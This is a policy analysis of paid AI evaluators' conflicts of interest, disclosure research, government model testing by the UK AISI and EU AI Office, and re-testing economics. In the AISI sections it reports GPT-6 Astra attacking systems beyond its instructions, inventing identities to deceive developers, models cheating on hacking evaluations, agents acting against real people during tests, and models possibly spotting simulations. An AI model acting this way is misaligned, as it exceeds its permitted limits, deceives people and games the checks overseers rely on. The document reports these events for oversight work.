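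The coin-jar result has a serious weakness, which Cain acknowledges. Students tended to undervalue the jars, so even the advisers paid for accuracy suggested less than the true average of $18.16. Inflated advice could therefore be closer to the true value, and an estimator who sensibly discounted it could end up further off. With disclosure, the average guess of $18.14 was almost exactly right, but individual guesses missed by more in both directions. Estimators still did worse with disclosure when Cain corrected for the undervaluation by measuring errors against the private estimates of the advisers paid for accuracy.

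A follow-up dealt with several of these problems by having 261 participants estimate the sale prices of four Pittsburgh houses. Estimators saw a photograph, a map and a detailed description of each house, and kept the same adviser for four rounds, so advisers had some reason to protect their reputations. Advisers copied out the disclosure by hand. Their average suggestion was about $204,000 when they earned more for accuracy, $236,000 with an undisclosed conflict of interest and $255,000 with a disclosed one. The houses sold for about $190,000 on average. This time, disclosure made estimators discount the advice significantly, which tended to bring their estimates closer to the true price.

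A direct replication again found that advisers exaggerated more when they disclosed, but found little or no effect on the estimators' answers. The pooled data from both studies showed that disclosure cost estimators money. The harm to people receiving advice is therefore less certain than the increase in exaggeration.

Knowing the direction of a bias may not be enough to correct it. In another experiment, Cain and Don Moore asked 112 students factual questions, such as the size of the US population, after showing them a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some students also read a warning that said whether the person making the suggestion wanted them to answer too high or too low. The suggestions strongly influenced the students' answers, and the warnings had no significant effect. Cain said at the time that the experiment had not been written up. The students also had little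 besides the suggestion to go on, whereas a regulator with the logs of a test has considerably more information.

The experiments in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure could reduce bias as well as increase it, depending on whether advisers thought their setting expected them to put clients first or themselves first. AI evaluation has no settled norm of this kind, and it isn't obvious who an evaluator's client is, because the developer signs the contract but the regulator and the public rely on the report.

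Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are sceptical of the positive results. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Professional bias is often harder to notice, even for the professional. An evaluator who believes that an odd result is a glitch may leave it out of the report without thinking of this as a favour to the client.

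### When the reader is an expert

A biased starting point can influence even experts. Cain cites an experiment in which changing a house's listed price shifted professional estate agents' valuations, although they were supposed to judge the house on its merits. An AI regulator who starts from a developer-funded report that rates a risk as "low" may be similarly influenced by that rating.

The strongest evidence on expert readers comes from a trial at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, which covered 885 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts submitted between June 2014 and January 2018 (John 2019, *The impact of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*). The trial randomized whether a reviewer saw the authors' full conflict-of-interest forms before reviewing the manuscript. Maderer (2019), in *Study*, a Carnegie Mellon announcement, reports that the forms had no effect on reviewers'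 recommendations, even when authors had declared conflicts. The forms also didn't change ratings of seven other aspects of the research, including its methods, conclusions and objectivity.

This large, randomised trial in a real setting gives reason to doubt that experts adjust their judgement once they know who paid. But it doesn't show that the reviewers were wrong to ignore the forms. They had each manuscript and may have thought its methods and data a better guide than the authors' finances. The trial also doesn't identify which papers were biased, so it can't show whether the reviewers should have marked some of them down.

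Unlike a reviewer, a regulator can demand the contract, question the evaluator or arrange another test. It may also have much less evidence to read. A reviewer gets a whole manuscript, whereas the public got only a summary after the OpenAI monitoring pilot. A regulator who receives only a summary has more reason than a reviewer to care about payment. Even so, the trial suggests that adding a payment form to the file may not change any decisions unless the regulator has rules for using it, such as reviewing every report written under a contingent payment more closely.

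### What AI vendors write about themselves

The closest evidence from AI comes from vendors' disclosures about their own products, where no evaluator is paid. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions that US state and local governments use when buying AI systems. They scored 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

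Vendors were good at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms received top marks for this. They said much less about how well the products worked. On 21 forms they gave no performance results, though on 18 of those they mentioned a measure. One vendor that did give a figure claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test. None of the reported tests used a publicly available dataset. On training data, 22 forms received the lowest possible score.

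Kuehnert and colleagues attribute much of this to incentives. The coalition of governments behind the form publishes completed FactSheets in a searchable registry, so vendors treat them partly as advertising. Vendors also worry that competitors will learn their methods through public-records requests. Some vendors don't have the information because they build on another company's model. The coalition mainly checks whether a form is complete, not whether its answers are accurate, and many local governments lack the expertise to check accuracy themselves.

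The study has limits as evidence about payment disclosure. The forms were voluntary, and a legal duty backed by fines could well produce better answers. Most of the vendors were small companies selling tools such as chatbots and permit-review software, and no comparison group used a different form. Kuehnert and colleagues also judged the answers without following what happened to the products.

It does suggest how a payment form might fail. A question such as "Describe any financial relationship with the evaluator" would invite a reply such as "standard commercial terms", which would be true and complete but give the regulator no useful information. Specific questions about amounts, dates and conditions would be harder to answer vaguely. The vendors' fear of public-records requests also supports giving some details to the regulator in confidence. One official said that a vendor gave a frank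 though imperfect answer because it "felt safe in the relationship". This is one person's account, and such a relationship could also make an official reluctant to press a vendor on a bad answer.

### A simulated evaluator that takes developers' money

Because real data on AI evaluators' finances are scarce, Dave and colleagues used a simulation to study evaluators that earn money from the companies they measure. Six simulated developers compete for 51 groups of customers over 40 rounds, while an evaluator publishes scores and a regulator, investors and the press respond. In the runs on evaluator capture, the evaluator charges developers for each submission and publishes their best score. Developers that pay also get early information about how new tests are scored. The evaluator never falsifies a result or lowers its standards.

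Dave and colleagues ran 30 versions in which fixed rules made the decisions and only two in which language models made them. The effect on competition differed between the two sets. Market concentration, measured from 0 to 1, rose by 0.041 with fixed rules, a change that could easily be chance, and fell by an average of 0.029 with language models. In both language-model runs, the gap between published scores and customers' satisfaction widened by about 0.01. The developer named Apex gained eight percentage points of market share on average while cutting the share of its budget spent on safety by two percentage points.

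Two runs are far too few to establish any of these effects. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses, and they chose some settings to make the mechanism visible. For example, they removed the usual delay before scores appear, which gives repeated submissions their largest effect. The simulation also leaves out conflict-of-interest disclosure and the evaluator's reputation, so it provides no evidence on whether disclosure would help.

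Besides making repeated attempts, as seen on Chatbot Arena, a developer could raise its scores by getting early information about the test, without any leniency from the evaluator. Dave and colleagues mention OpenAI's funding of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, which raises a related concern because a developer that pays for a test may learn about its contents before its competitors do. They outline a simulation of this kind of sponsorship but have not run it. A rule that covers only payments to the evaluator who runs a test would miss payments to the people who wrote it.

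### How much carries over to frontier AI

The best-supported laboratory finding is that advisers exaggerate more after disclosing, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the setting. A student adviser who inflated a coin jar's value had no career at stake, and the estimator couldn't inspect the adviser's working. AI evaluators sign their reports and will probably want to work in the field for years. But they depend on very few clients, and an evaluator that offends one of three possible buyers loses much more than an auditor that offends one of hundreds.

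Competition between AI evaluators is unlikely to improve their reports as it might improve advice elsewhere. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy gave advisers in a coin-jar experiment reputations to protect. They conclude that disclosure can make advice worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But those clients use the advice themselves, whereas AI evaluators compete mainly for developers, who may prefer a lenient evaluator. The regulator who reads the report usually has no say in who wrote it.

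The effect of a disclosure rule is much harder to detect when failures are rarely observed. Bankruptcies and defaults eventually expose some bad audits and ratings, and the coins in a jar can be counted. Suppose, hypothetically, that evaluators passed 30% of dangerous models before a rule and 20% afterwards. A researcher would need about 290 dangerous models from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. A fall from 70% to 20% would require only about a dozen from each period. In either case, the researcher would have to know which models were dangerous, including those that passed and have not yet harmed anyone.

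The two main experiments by Cain and his colleagues also differed in how much the estimators knew. In one, they saw a jar of coins for ten seconds, so those who distrusted the advice had little to replace it with, and disclosure made their errors larger. In the other, they had studied a house's size, age and location. They could use a disclosed conflict more sensibly, and discounting the advice tended to bring them closer to the truth. The experiments differed in other ways too, so the extra information may not fully explain the results. A regulator with no independent view of a model is still in roughly the position of the coin-jar estimators, because it can distrust a developer-funded report but has no good way to work out what the report should have said.

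## What governments can test themselves

A regulator that distrusts a developer-funded report can try to test the model itself. To do so, it needs legal authority to obtain the model and act on what it finds, and deep enough access, which often means a version with the safeguards switched off. It also needs staff who can design a hard test and work out why a model failed it, and enough computing power and time to run the test properly. Together these make up its testing capacity.

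To test a model, a government needs both access to it and skilled staff who have time to examine it. The UK has skilled testers but no legal right to demand models. The European Union has that right, but several scholars doubt that it has enough testers.

### Testing with the developer's consent

Britain set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. It is the best-funded government AI body in the world, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The British government claimed in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) that the institute's testing team was also the biggest. AISI hired 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024, and its technical team had more than 30 people by May 2024. Some of its leaders came from DeepMind and Oxford.

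None of these people has a legal right to see an unreleased model. In November 2026 a House of Commons committee listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten critical weaknesses in British safeguards, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. AISI relies on voluntary agreements. It has worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models, expanded its research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and agreed in May 2026 to work with Microsoft on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Through these agreements, AISI has examined a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 and tried to defeat the monitors that developers use inside their own companies.

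Another government can interrupt this access. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Anthropic did not supply its Mythos 5.1 model, saying that only a set of US organisations had access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had pre-release access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

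The Trump administration then changed its mind, as the Telegraph reported on 11 October and The Straits Times relayed in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country that depends on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", and did not promise that the testing would last (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

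AISI can always test open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, assessed one of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. CAISI also tests closed models with the developers' consent. The US Commerce Department told CAISI to make voluntary agreements with developers when it gave the center its present name and role in 2025. CAISI's predecessor and AISI had already jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the models' release in late 2024.

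But developers have more reason to cooperate with an American test than a British one, even if their agreement is voluntary, because the US government may block their releases. Business Standard reports that earlier in 2026 it blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

### The European power to compel access

Of these three bodies, only the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, can compel a developer to provide access. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, studied the EU and 19 other jurisdictions with no frontier developer of their own. They found that, of the 20, only the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, and that almost every evaluation body lacks the power to act on its findings.

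In the European Union, Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the developer complies with the Act, if the information the Commission has already requested isn't enough to tell. The Office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, particularly after a panel of independent scientists raises an alert. It must first consult the European AI Board, on which the member states sit, and it may start with a "structured dialogue" about the developer's own tests and safeguards.

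The Commission can then request access through an API, the connection that software uses to query a model, or by other technical means, including source code. The Commission must state in its request the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing. It has been able to impose those fines since 2 August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 93 it can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

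These powers suit an investigation better than routine testing before every release. The Office has to establish its grounds, consult the Board and set a deadline, and by then the developer may have a newer model. A developer could also argue that the powers don't cover a model it uses only internally or never offers in Europe.

Article 92 allows the Commission to appoint experts to do the testing on its behalf, who must have the necessary skills and be independent of any AI provider. The Commission must also adopt detailed rules for evaluations and for choosing the experts. To prepare these rules, a European network of evaluators peer-reviewed outside assessments of models at a workshop in spring 2025, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations*. He noted that such reviews might increase AI companies' worries about confidentiality.

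The AI Office may not have the people and money to use these powers often. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, cite research that finds it has too few resources for the amount of evidence the Act requires. They also cite others who argue that a rigorous audit takes more than sending a model questions, so the access to source code in Article 92 could matter a great deal.

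Burnat and Davidson's model gives a reason to value the power even if the Office rarely uses it. In the model, a company decides how much to spend on preventing harm and pays a penalty only if someone obtains verifiable evidence against it. In their worked example, the probability of harm is 0.37 when customers can't easily switch to another supplier and nobody has independent audit rights. It falls to 0.27 if switching becomes easier, and to zero if a strong audit right is added. They chose the numbers for illustration, and the zero depends on how strong they assume the audit right to be. The effect also requires the company to expect a penalty for an unfavourable result, which the Commission can impose but AISI can't.

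### What AISI learned from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

AISI has published enough about its hacking tests to show what a government can find out. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on short puzzles in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model had five attempts at each puzzle, with up to 50 million tokens on the harder ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI later scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 71.4% and Mythos Preview at 68.6%. Mythos Preview's two scores differ by 4.4 points, more than the 2.8 points between the two models, so the ranking is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is better.

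AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to take over step by step. The Last Ones is a weakly defended company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to take over. Cooling Tower involves industrial equipment. Zero Energy, the newest, is a better-protected company network, and AISI built no deliberate route into it. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) gives the May results in the table. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) gives the run counts for Zero Energy, which AISI published in December.

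| Model | Range | Runs that took over the network | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| Mythos Preview, April | Cooling Tower | None | AISI |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, May | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | Shah |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, May | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | Shah |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | Mathur |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 (an unrelated fault cut a twelfth short) | Mathur |
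| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | Mathur |

A single success in such a test shows that the model can take over the network under those conditions. If it succeeds in all 12 of 12 runs, its true success rate under those conditions is very likely above about 78%.

Failures are harder to interpret. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary computer systems of Cooling Tower, so AISI learned little about whether it could attack industrial equipment. On The Last Ones, it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps and was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens. AISI therefore expected it to do better with more tokens.

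The results also go out of date quickly. A month after the April test, a newer version of the same model solved Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before. The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could easily be chance with so few runs. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. That prediction proved wrong within the year and would have misled a regulator who relied on it.

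AISI was fairly open about what it had left out. The Last Ones had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but no security team to respond to an attack, no real users and no cloud services. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that AISI had turned off one of Windows' main protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. AISI also misconfigured a router, which let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first, so they effectively started inside the network.

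The models had no safeguards against hacking, so these results measure what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

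In a separate test, AISI examined whether a model would attack systems it had no permission to attack. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI ran the model in a simulated internet and told it which systems it could work on. In 29.2% of runs, the model carried out a complete supply-chain attack on targets outside its instructions. In such an attack, an attacker slips harmful code into software that others use. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-6 Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews. When AISI made the limits more explicit, the model still occasionally attacked.

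GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, so some of the attacks look more like a serious misreading of instructions than defiance. AISI considers the test's main limitation to be that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. Government testers face this problem too. In an earlier AISI experiment, an AI agent running inside the institute's testing system worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator.

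### Cheap runs and expensive tests

A single run costs little. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security. At those prices, the successful runs cost roughly $2,000 in total for GPT-6.2 Astra and $4,700 for GPT-6 Astra. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that a run of 100 million tokens on an older range cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro.

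Most of the money probably goes to paying people. To take invented figures, if four specialists had each earned $15,000 a month for the five months it took to build Zero Energy, their work would have cost $300,000, about 150 times as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs. AISI will also have to keep replacing its ranges, because a range that every strong model can solve no longer shows which model is more dangerous.

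Checking the runs also takes skilled work. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, so evaluators may not be able to tell from a score alone whether a model solved the task as intended. Someone has to read the records of what the model did, and software can do only part of that work.

Tests of this kind can also cause harm. On 28 July 2026 the security team at AISI noticed unusual data leaving AISI's systems. AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet 19 times, across 10 of the 122 runs of one hacking challenge. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and had changed its security by October. The incident weakens any claim that a government institute is automatically a safer place to test dangerous models than a developer's offices.

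### Firms that work for governments and developers

Governments also bring in private firms. The American security company SpecterOps helped AISI build Zero Energy. Irregular worked with AISI on its study of token limits and also tested GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges in Irregular's test suite, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These collaborations don't by themselves show who paid whom. The payments to the research group Epoch AI are clearer. AISI paid it in 2024 to interview AI researchers about the automation of their work, and OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that Epoch built.

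A firm that works for both developers and governments has useful experience because it has seen how several developers' models behave. But it may earn much more from developers than from the government. Suppose a firm gets $3 million a year from a developer and $300,000 from a regulator that has hired it to re-test that developer's model. An unfavourable result could cost the firm ten times what the regulator pays it. The regulator would then have hired a second evaluator with much the same conflict of interest as the first, and might not know it unless the firm had to disclose its income from developers. A firm that helped write a government test could also help a developer client prepare for it, even unintentionally.

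The AI Act treats these conflicts more strictly than disclosure would, because it requires experts to be independent of every provider, not only the one they examine. If the Commission applied this requirement strictly, it would avoid most such conflicts but might also exclude many of the people who know the most about testing frontier models. A looser rule could exclude only people who had recently worked for the developer being examined, but there are so few large developers that even this could rule out a good part of the field.

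### Whether to build the capacity inside government

In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues set out the case for government institutes that write their own tests. Such an institute can use classified information, which matters for some tests involving weapons, and it doesn't depend on developers for its next contract. They also caution against overestimating the need for secrecy. For instance, a test can measure how well a model helps with ordinary laboratory problems without using classified material on dangerous germs.

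Thurnherr and colleagues' case against in-house government testing is mainly about cost and speed. Government agencies tend to avoid risky spending and are slow to build expertise in a new field, while private firms can attract specialists and try methods that may not work. Testing entirely in-house also does little to develop other evaluators. They therefore favour a mixture, in which governments take the larger role where a failure would be most harmful and private evaluators have the wrong incentives. Where a danger is urgent and no good test exists, they would give the job to whoever can do it fastest.

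Civil service salaries can't compete with shares in a company that may soon be worth a trillion dollars, and the Commons committee noted that AISI's work depends on its ability to attract talent. AISI's early growth shows that a government can hire good people quickly if it makes an effort, though keeping them for years may be harder. If staff leave for developers, those who remain may be testing a future employer's models, a conflict of interest similar to the one external evaluators face.

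Political pressure may be harder to avoid. An institute has no client, but it answers to ministers, who may want developers to invest in their country or want to avoid a quarrel with an ally. An institute that tests by consent also needs developers' goodwill. De Zoete told MPs that AISI's "trusted relationships" enabled it to test important models. METR and Redwood admitted that fear of deterring developers influenced how they wrote about the Hugging Face incident. AISI has a similar reason for caution, even though it charges no fees.

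There is little public evidence that AISI has been gentle so far. In September it published its findings on GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks, which were embarrassing for OpenAI. By December it had tested GPT-6.2 Astra without the public version's safeguards, and it almost certainly needed OpenAI's help to do so. That is encouraging, but OpenAI could have refused to help.

The Commons committee wants AISI to keep providing technical evidence, and a separate new regulator to have the legal power to require independent checks of developers' safety claims and to delay or prohibit a model's release. For now, the government still relies on voluntary cooperation. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. A British law could make access a condition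 of selling a model in Britain, so that AISI depended less on the companies' goodwill, but it could not stop the US government from telling an American company to keep a model in the United States.

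## Using government tests to check private evaluations

A government that can test only some models itself has to choose which ones. It can spot-check private evaluations by re-testing a sample of the models that external evaluators have assessed. Payment disclosure can help it choose the sample, and evaluators who know they may be checked have a reason to report honestly.

### Choosing which models to re-test

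In the invented example, 83 of the 100 models pass. Of these, 38 were evaluated for a flat fee and 2 of them are dangerous, while 45 were evaluated under contingent payment and 7 of them are dangerous. Suppose the government can re-test 20 models, and each re-test reliably shows whether a model is dangerous. If it picks at random from all 83, it finds 20 × 9/83 = 2.2 dangerous models on average. If it knows the payment terms and picks at random from only the 45, it finds 20 × 7/45 = 3.1 on average.

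| Re-tests available | Dangerous models found, chosen at random | Dangerous models found, contingent payment first | Gain from disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| 45 | 4.9 | 7.0 | 2.1 |
| 60 | 6.5 | 7.8 | 1.3 |
| 83 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

If the government runs no re-tests, it finds none of the nine dangerous models, whether or not it knows the payment terms. With 83 re-tests, it finds all nine even without knowing the terms. Disclosure helps most at 45 re-tests, which is just enough to cover every pass obtained under contingent payment. A real government would probably budget its specialists' time in weeks rather than count tests, but the arithmetic would be the same.

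Targeting the 20 re-tests raises their yield by 43% in this example. Studies of other inspectors suggest the gain can be larger. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) studied a programme in which the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, chose some of its inspections at random. Each of these inspections prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%. They estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where an inspection would help most, and nearly twice as many by simply inspecting those where it expected the most injuries.

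In the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, paid for extra pollution inspections and required the regulator to assign them at random. The sample was 960 plants, of which 481 got the extra inspections, according to a summary of the same name by J-PAL, a research centre that runs such trials. The number of inspections more than doubled, but compliance rose only slightly. From a model fitted to the results, Duflo and colleagues estimate that the inspections the regulator targeted itself cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though it had poor information about the plants. Payment terms would also be poor information about an AI model, since 38 of the 45 models that pass under contingent payment are safe, but they could still be good enough to help a government choose which models to test.

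An AI regulator that used payment terms to choose which models to re-test would still have to re-test some that passed under flat fees, to check that passes under contingent payment are riskier. It would need to re-test roughly 135 models of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap in the example (15.6% against 5.3%) at the usual level of statistical significance.

### When a test is worth its cost

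The same limits appear if the government weighs the cost of a test against the harm it prevents. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model does society 100 units of harm and that a re-test would prevent the release. Re-testing a model is then worth 100 times the chance that it is dangerous. This value is 5.3 if the model passed under a flat fee, 15.6 if it passed under contingent payment, and 10.8 if it passed and the government doesn't know the payment terms.

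| Cost of one re-test | Without the payment terms | With the payment terms | Saving from disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5.3 | Re-test all 83 | Re-test all 83 | None |
| 8 | Re-test all 83 | Re-test 45 | 104 |
| 13 | Re-test none | Re-test 45 | 115 |
| Above 15.6 | Re-test none | Re-test none | None |

When a re-test costs 8, disclosure lets the government skip 38 re-tests that would have cost 304 in total and prevented 200 of harm. When a re-test costs 13, the government would not test without disclosure, but with it spends 585 on re-tests that prevent 700 of harm. The net saving from disclosure peaks at about 212, when a re-test costs 10.8 and a government without the payment terms would be nearly indifferent between testing and not testing.

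These limits rise with the harm a dangerous release would cause. If that harm were $1 billion, disclosure would change the decision to re-test only when a re-test cost between about $53 million and $156 million, and AISI's published costs suggest that few tests cost nearly that much. A government that expected such harm should re-test every model that passes a private evaluation. Disclosure would then help it only while it lacked the staff to do so.

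### Refusing or discounting a report

A regulator with no testers can still use the payment terms if it has the power to refuse a report. It can hold back only the 45 models that passed under contingent payment, instead of all 83. Suppose holding back a safe model counts as a loss of 10 and releasing a dangerous one still counts as a loss of 100. Disclosure then cuts the total loss from 740 to 580, of which 380 comes from safe models held back and 200 from the two dangerous ones released.

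A regulator that refuses a report could ask the developer for a second test by an evaluator on a flat fee instead of banning the model. If the two evaluators' mistakes are unrelated, 1.4 of the 7 dangerous models and 34.2 of the 38 safe ones would pass again, and a model that passed both tests would have a 3.9% chance of being dangerous. The developer would pay for the second test, and the regulator would need officials who can read a contract but wouldn't need a laboratory.

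A regulator could also treat a report written under a contingent contract as if it had found insufficient evidence, the finding that Kalkar and colleagues recommend. Brundage and colleagues note that AEF-1, the voluntary standard for evaluations, requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. A regulator or a large customer could therefore decline reports that don't follow the standard. Under most current laws, though, officials can't reject a report.

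### Making a false pass too risky

Spot checks can also change what evaluators report in the first place. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer offers an evaluator $50,000 for passing a model that should fail. If the government catches the false pass, the evaluator loses its licence and with it $400,000 of future profit. The offer stops being worth taking once

chance of being caught × $400,000 > $50,000

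which means a chance above 12.5%. To get there, the government would have to re-test 11 of the 83 models that passed.

If the government can't see the payments, it has to allow for the largest offer a developer might plausibly make. If hidden offers could reach $200,000, it needs a 50% chance of catching a false pass, which takes 42 re-tests. Disclosure that reliably limited offers to $50,000 would save 31 of those re-tests. A rule that revealed only the fee would save none, because the evaluator might still hope for a training contract or a job worth $200,000.

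A bigger penalty can replace some of the testing. If an evaluator has a 12.5% chance of being caught, a loss of $1.6 million would deter it from taking a $200,000 offer. But a small nonprofit can't lose more than it has. Developers may also keep hiring an evaluator that the government has caught being lenient, so the government has to impose the penalty.

Deterrence is a reason to spread re-tests beyond the most suspicious contracts. If the government uses all 20 re-tests on the 45 passes obtained under contingent payment, each has a 44% chance of being re-tested, and evaluators on a flat fee know that nobody will check them. If it moves five re-tests to the flat-fee passes, the chance is 33% for a contingent-payment pass and 13% for a flat-fee pass. The government then finds 2.6 dangerous models on average instead of 3.1, but every evaluator has some reason to be careful.

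*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) explains how government rewards for each dangerous model an evaluator catches could backfire. In its model, thorough testing costs evaluators more than it earns them, so they do superficial work unless the government pays them to do better. The government can't tell good evaluators from bad ones, so a flat subsidy changes nothing. Rewarding catches can also fail, because AI companies can see how good their evaluator is, and some behave safely only when it is good. A good evaluator then has nothing to catch and earns no reward, so it stops investing in better tests.

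Bova et al. recommend paying auditors unless the government finds evidence that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have detected. They point out that this requires the government to be good at monitoring the market, because an auditor whose misses are never discovered would be paid for doing nothing. The benefits are also weaker with about ten AI companies than with fifty, and the frontier market is even more concentrated.

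### The Gujarat experiment

Nobody appears to have tested spot checks on AI evaluators experimentally. Dave and colleagues describe how their simulation could include a regulator that later verifies a developer's promised safety spending and penalises a breach, but they have not run that version. The closest real-world evidence comes from pollution auditors in Gujarat.

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court introduced yearly audits for industrial plants with high pollution potential. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who took readings in three seasons and sent a report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification over inaccurate reports. But the board hardly checked their work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480)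 on average for an audit, less than the estimated cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some auditors probably never took them all.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial of a different system, which the researchers ran with the board in 2009 and 2010. The trial covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left the other 240 in the old one.

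| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid, and how much | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool, a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Re-tests | None that auditors expected | Unannounced, for a random 20% of readings |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on agreement with the re-tests |
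| Auditors' dust readings just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-test dust readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |

Engineering colleges did the re-tests, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. These colleges held a different class of certificate and never audited this type of plant, so they were not competing with the auditors for clients. Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also had some plants in the old system re-tested, without warning their auditors, to find out how honest the ordinary reports were.

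Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. For dust from boiler chimneys, auditors reported 7% of readings over the limit, while the re-tests found 59% over it. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, though the last two rows of the table show that some remained. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors choosing to join it can't explain the whole improvement.

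About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system polluted an average of 0.21 standard deviations less than the others. Some of this difference came from a few very dirty plants in the old system, and capping their readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes the result as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants, but Duflo and colleagues found a statistically significant reduction only for water.

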